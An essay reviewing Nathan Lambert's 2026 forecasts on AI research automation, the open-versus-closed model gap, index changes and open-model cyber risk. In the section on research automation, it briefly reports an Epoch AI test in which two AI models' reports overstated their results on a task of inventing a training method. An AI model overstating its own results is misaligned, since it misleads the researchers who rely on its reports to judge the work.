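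The law sets a ceiling only while people still do that 10%, and agents can handle a growing share of the work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October, agents at OpenAI completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March, the month of Lambert's post. The results were uneven, as he would expect, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code that serves models to users. The 25% figure counts slightly against his expectation that engineering will be automated well before research judgment.

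Lambert's case is stronger on new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, without having seen it. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the method. This is only one task, but it directly tests the kind of ability Lambert thinks models lack.

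Lambert's central forecast in the March post is that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He gave it a few years, so it isn't due yet, and he didn't say how he would measure progress. On METR's measure, progress has been exponential so far. But the labs' spending on computing power has also grown exponentially, so Lambert could reply that each step costs them more and more. In April 2025, he suggested one sign to watch for: if he is right, labs should use a shrinking share of their computing power for research and a growing share for serving customers. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which shows heavy use but not the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to research.

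By September 2026 he had moved somewhat towards the faster forecasts. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) kept the three frictions but said a podcast with OpenAI's Noam Brown had made him appreciate how much labs can speed up in the short term by running thousands of agents. He now expected designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster in the near future, but he didn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses. He wrote that foundational breakthroughs requiring imagination would change his mind, and that he was unsure whether the labs had already seen some in private.

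Three days later he asked JS Denain of Epoch AI that question in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*. Denain didn't think the labs' published data were strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent had been doubling every month, but he warned that they might just have switched from ChatGPT.

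Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. AI experts did better than professional forecasters and the public but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Like the experts, Lambert underestimated the pace, but his error was milder than many because he never doubted that models would keep improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers.

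It is also too early to judge his rejection of *AI 2027*. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence next year and puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil, the more skeptical guest, puts it at about 20%.

Lambert's most testable forecast on this subject is also one of his latest. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, or between October 2028 and October 2029. He means at least the choice of architecture and data for today's kind of model. This is a notable change from April 2025, when he wrote that data would not be an easy problem for AI. More forecasts may follow, since the title of his December 2 podcast with Brand includes "2027 RSI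 Predictions."

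## Forecasts about the gap between open and closed models in 2026

Brand and Lambert published their 2026 predictions behind a paywall in December 2025, but they discussed them on a podcast the following July. They mention two in *Open models recap*: the best open models would stay within a few months of the best closed ones, and open models would grow past two trillion parameters. The transcript seems to mix up the speakers in places, so it is safest to credit these recollections to both men.

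The prediction about size was bold, and it came true. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the largest open models still had only about a trillion parameters in April 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with about three trillion, on July 16. On the podcast, the two men added that an open model of five or ten trillion parameters before the end of the year would surprise them.

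The prediction about the gap also held, but it was hard to get wrong. The podcast speakers admitted that they "didn't put a concrete number" on it, so a gap of three, six or nine months would have counted. The prediction would have failed only if open models had caught up or fallen about a year behind. Early in 2026, Turing Post reported Lambert's view that open models would never catch up.

### Why Lambert expected the gap to grow

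In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the gap was "holding steady" at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine months. He was more pessimistic in March, when Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* described the gap as having always been 6 to 18 months and "more likely to grow than shrink."

One reason was financial. Lambert thought progress now came from combining many small and medium improvements, which takes a large and expensive organization, and few companies had a commercial reason to give their models away.

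He also thought rivals would find the newest training methods harder to copy. Developers train agents in "environments," which are practice settings with a task, some tools and a way to check the result. An environment might contain a broken program and tests that pass once the agent has fixed it. When chatbots were the main product, rivals could train on a closed model's answers, but they can't collect the environments because those never leave the lab. Lambert expected the gap to widen most in fields such as law and healthcare, where the useful data isn't on the public web. He expected open models to stay close in coding, because so much code is public.

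In April, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) gave product feedback as another reason closed models could keep an advantage. When people use Claude Code or Codex at work, Anthropic and OpenAI can learn which tasks go wrong and may be able to train on the results, while Alibaba gets no such feedback when a hospital runs Qwen on its own machines.

Lambert also judged the gap without benchmarks, by watching for an open equivalent to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had made coding agents plainly useful in December 2025. In a May essay carried by PodRocket, he observed that five to six months had passed without one. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 13, and Lambert (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that it had crossed that threshold. That makes the gap about six months, the same as his February estimate.

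### Kimi K3 and the July admission

Kimi K3 made Lambert doubt the forecast. He said in July that he had expected the cost of training to widen the gap, but "it seems like it's going the opposite direction." Brand, who had been using K3 for his own programming, put it at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. He found its code simpler and easier to read, but it missed unusual cases that OpenAI's Codex caught.

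The explanations they discussed weaken each of Lambert's earlier arguments. He had come to think that Chinese labs get more out of their money, perhaps because salaries and computing power cost less in China. If a new generation of models costs Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot only $4 billion, to use his made-up figures, a smaller budget needn't mean a worse model. A Moonshot engineer had offered another reason, that catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier.

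Chinese labs also seemed to have more chips than before. Some were made in China, and others were Nvidia chips that the labs had smuggled in or used in countries such as Malaysia. As for the environments, Lambert and Brand had visited Chinese labs in the spring and found that they bought surprisingly little outside training data. By July they were hearing of new Chinese companies selling it, although Brand wasn't sure the labs had told them everything. Having few customers also helped, because a lab that doesn't have to serve a billion users can spend more of its computing power on training.

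Lambert didn't choose between these explanations, which lead to different forecasts. If following is cheaper than leading, open models can stay close to closed models indefinitely but will not overtake them. A real cost advantage might let open models overtake. If the extra chips matter most, the gap depends on how strictly the US enforces its export rules.

He was firmer about distillation, betting in April that restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models. In July he explained that copied answers help in the imitation stage of post-training, but the strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning, which can involve tens of millions of attempts. Having a top closed model grade them all would be slow and "insanely expensive." Anthropic and OpenAI published posts on defenses against distillation this autumn, so the Chinese models of 2027 may show whether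 he was right.

### How a new index quadrupled the gap

In late October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, again with about three trillion parameters. It scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark average published by the company Artificial Analysis. Lambert (2026) discussed the result with Brand on October 25 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. They were impressed but wary, because early users disagreed about how good the model was and it did much worse on some tests outside the index.

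Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version. K3.1 Pro scored 46, GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, although the models were the same. The new version has harder tests of science and coding, and 60% of it now comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for.

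One of the new tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, has agents carry out scientific research tasks and makes up 15% of the index. Lambert recalled that K3.1 Pro was about 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra on it. If the index is a simple weighted average, that test accounts for about 3 points of the 11-point gap between them on the index.

In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) agreed that the old index had scored open models too highly, and that the best OpenAI and Anthropic models were "a major step ahead" in flexibility and reliability. But he thought the new index measured where the frontier was heading, rather than the repetitive work that companies would mostly use open models for. He also disliked its private questions, because outsiders can't find mistakes in tests they can't see.

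Lambert deserves some credit for betting in February that the old index was "a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier," since its makers in effect agreed eight months later. Open models were also weakest in specialized science, much as his March argument implied. But the jump from 3 points to 12 can't show that the gap grew in 2026, because the same models were scored on different tests. He expects the leading open labs to make "substantial steps" on the new index with their next big models, which he thought were two to three months away, between late December and late January.

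### Measuring the gap in months

A gap in months is easier to compare over time than a gap in points. Lambert counts the months from the release of the closed model that the open model has just beaten. A stricter count would start a little later, when a closed model first reached the open model's score.

Lambert put Amazon's Ergo six months behind, saying that it scored about 38 on the new index and had passed GPT-5.5. The dates suggest that six months is a minimum, because Epoch AI was already using GPT-5.5 as a reference point by the end of May. But if GPT-5.5 scored below 38, the first closed model to reach 38 came out later, and the gap would be shorter. Brand said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new model about every six weeks, so measuring from a different closed model could change the gap by about a month.

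Lambert used the same method to estimate that the best Chinese models were four to six months behind closed models and earlier American ones eight to nine. Epoch AI's own index supports his estimate for the Chinese models. It shows the best open models trailing by an average of four months from January 2026, and most of those models were Chinese.

The date when the gap closes is also debatable. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 but promised the weights for July 27, and it planned to keep K3.1 Pro to itself for about two weeks. Lambert thought it might take another month before other companies could adapt a model as large as K3. For a hospital that wants to run the model on its own machines, a gap counted as four months could be more than five.

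The gap in months did not grow in 2026. Lambert estimated it at about six months in February and four to six in December, at least for Chinese models. But closed models have been improving faster than before, so each month of delay now means a larger difference in ability. METR's figures for the length of task a model can complete allow a rough estimate of this effect. When that length doubled every seven months, a model six months behind could handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader could. At the recent rate, with a doubling every 3.6 months, it could handle tasks only about 31% as long. Lambert's March forecast was therefore wrong about the gap in months but may well be right about the gap in ability.

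### The bets with dates

In one of his April bets, Lambert expected Chinese open-model labs to have trouble raising funds "as soon as later this year," and their models to show the effects three to nine months after that. He set no deadline, so he wouldn't be proven wrong if the labs had no funding trouble by the end of December.

The deadline for this bet has not yet passed, and the evidence so far is mixed. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell sharply in July, and more developers now use licenses that require large customers to pay a share of their revenue. But Amazon and Meta use such licenses too, and neither is short of money. China's president, Xi Jinping, also publicly backed open-source AI in July, which may make funding easier to get.

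It is also too early to judge his bet that American open models will slowly regain ground in adoption from early 2027. He has since become more hopeful, because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. Nvidia's funding may be a problem. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback and expected much of the company's funding for open models to disappear. By December, he and Brand were calling the episode "Jensen's blip." The fairest test of his bet will be the number of new downloads and adaptations each month.

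Lambert's boldest bet had a clear deadline. In July, he and Brand updated their December ranking of model makers, with Moonshot and Zhipu at the top and DeepSeek and Qwen close behind. Lambert guessed that by late November an American company would have joined the leading group, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection. Several American companies did announce or release open models that autumn:

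| Company | Model | Date | In Lambert's July guess? | Lambert's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Beam | Introduced October 5 | Yes | Weaker than Muse Spark Open |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Mid-October | No | Behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | Yes | About level with GLM-5.3 |
| Amazon | Ergo | December 1 | No | Above GLM-5.3, below Kimi K3.1 Pro |
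| Nvidia | Nemotron 4 Super | Announced for early 2027 | Yes | Not yet released |

Thinking Machines came closest by the deadline. Its model roughly matched one that Zhipu, a member of the leading group, had released in August, but in mid-November Lambert still considered it "far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro." He described Ergo as the first American open model to trail the frontier by about as little as the Chinese ones. It was released on December 1 by a company that he hadn't named and that had closed its main AI lab in July. The bet was partly right, because the Americans did catch up quickly, though not through the companies he expected.

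### "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?"

Lambert reviews his own judgment most clearly on security. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected defenders. Many people concluded that an open model with the same skills would be a disaster. Lambert disagreed, although he admitted he didn't know how bad the world's software was. Open models usually take 6 to 18 months to catch up, and he called this delay a "total blessing" because it gives people time to prepare.

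The delay turned out to be shorter. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on August 18, a little over four months after the Mythos announcement, and Lambert considers it the open model that crossed the threshold. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders benefit too. They published this analysis through Anthropic, which sells closed models, so like Lambert they have a stake in the argument.

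Lambert made his strongest claim in a post that *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) dates to October 6. He wrote that he saw little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, and that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He argued that people who warned about open models had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong."

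Later that month, there was a wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks that some called "Black October." Critics also objected that AI safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) looked for examples and found the podcast host Rob Wiblin saying that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster," and Anthropic writing that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe." Only Wiblin's remark clearly supports Lambert's case, since Anthropic's is a conditional warning that could still prove correct.

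He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that it might be the wrong word for an expensive, turbulent change in how companies secure their software. He gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He said he was nervous about his position and was not a security expert, but he "largely" stood by the claim. He still thought an open Mythos would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden break, and that companies would adopt open models for defense faster than most attackers could use them.

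His evidence for this is weak. A month is a short time in which to discover attacks, let alone work out which model the attackers used. GLM-5.3 is also a poor stand-in for a leak in April, because defenders had been using Mythos for months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders would not have had this head start if the leak had happened in April. The claim about April can't be scored because nobody can observe what would have happened, and it is too early to say whether the warnings about today's open models were wrong.

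Two weeks after the review, Lambert made a forecast that is easier to check, writing that nobody had yet seen hackers use a well-known Chinese open model for a major attack, but that this was "a matter of when, not if." In December he added that one such attack could end Americans' access to Chinese models.
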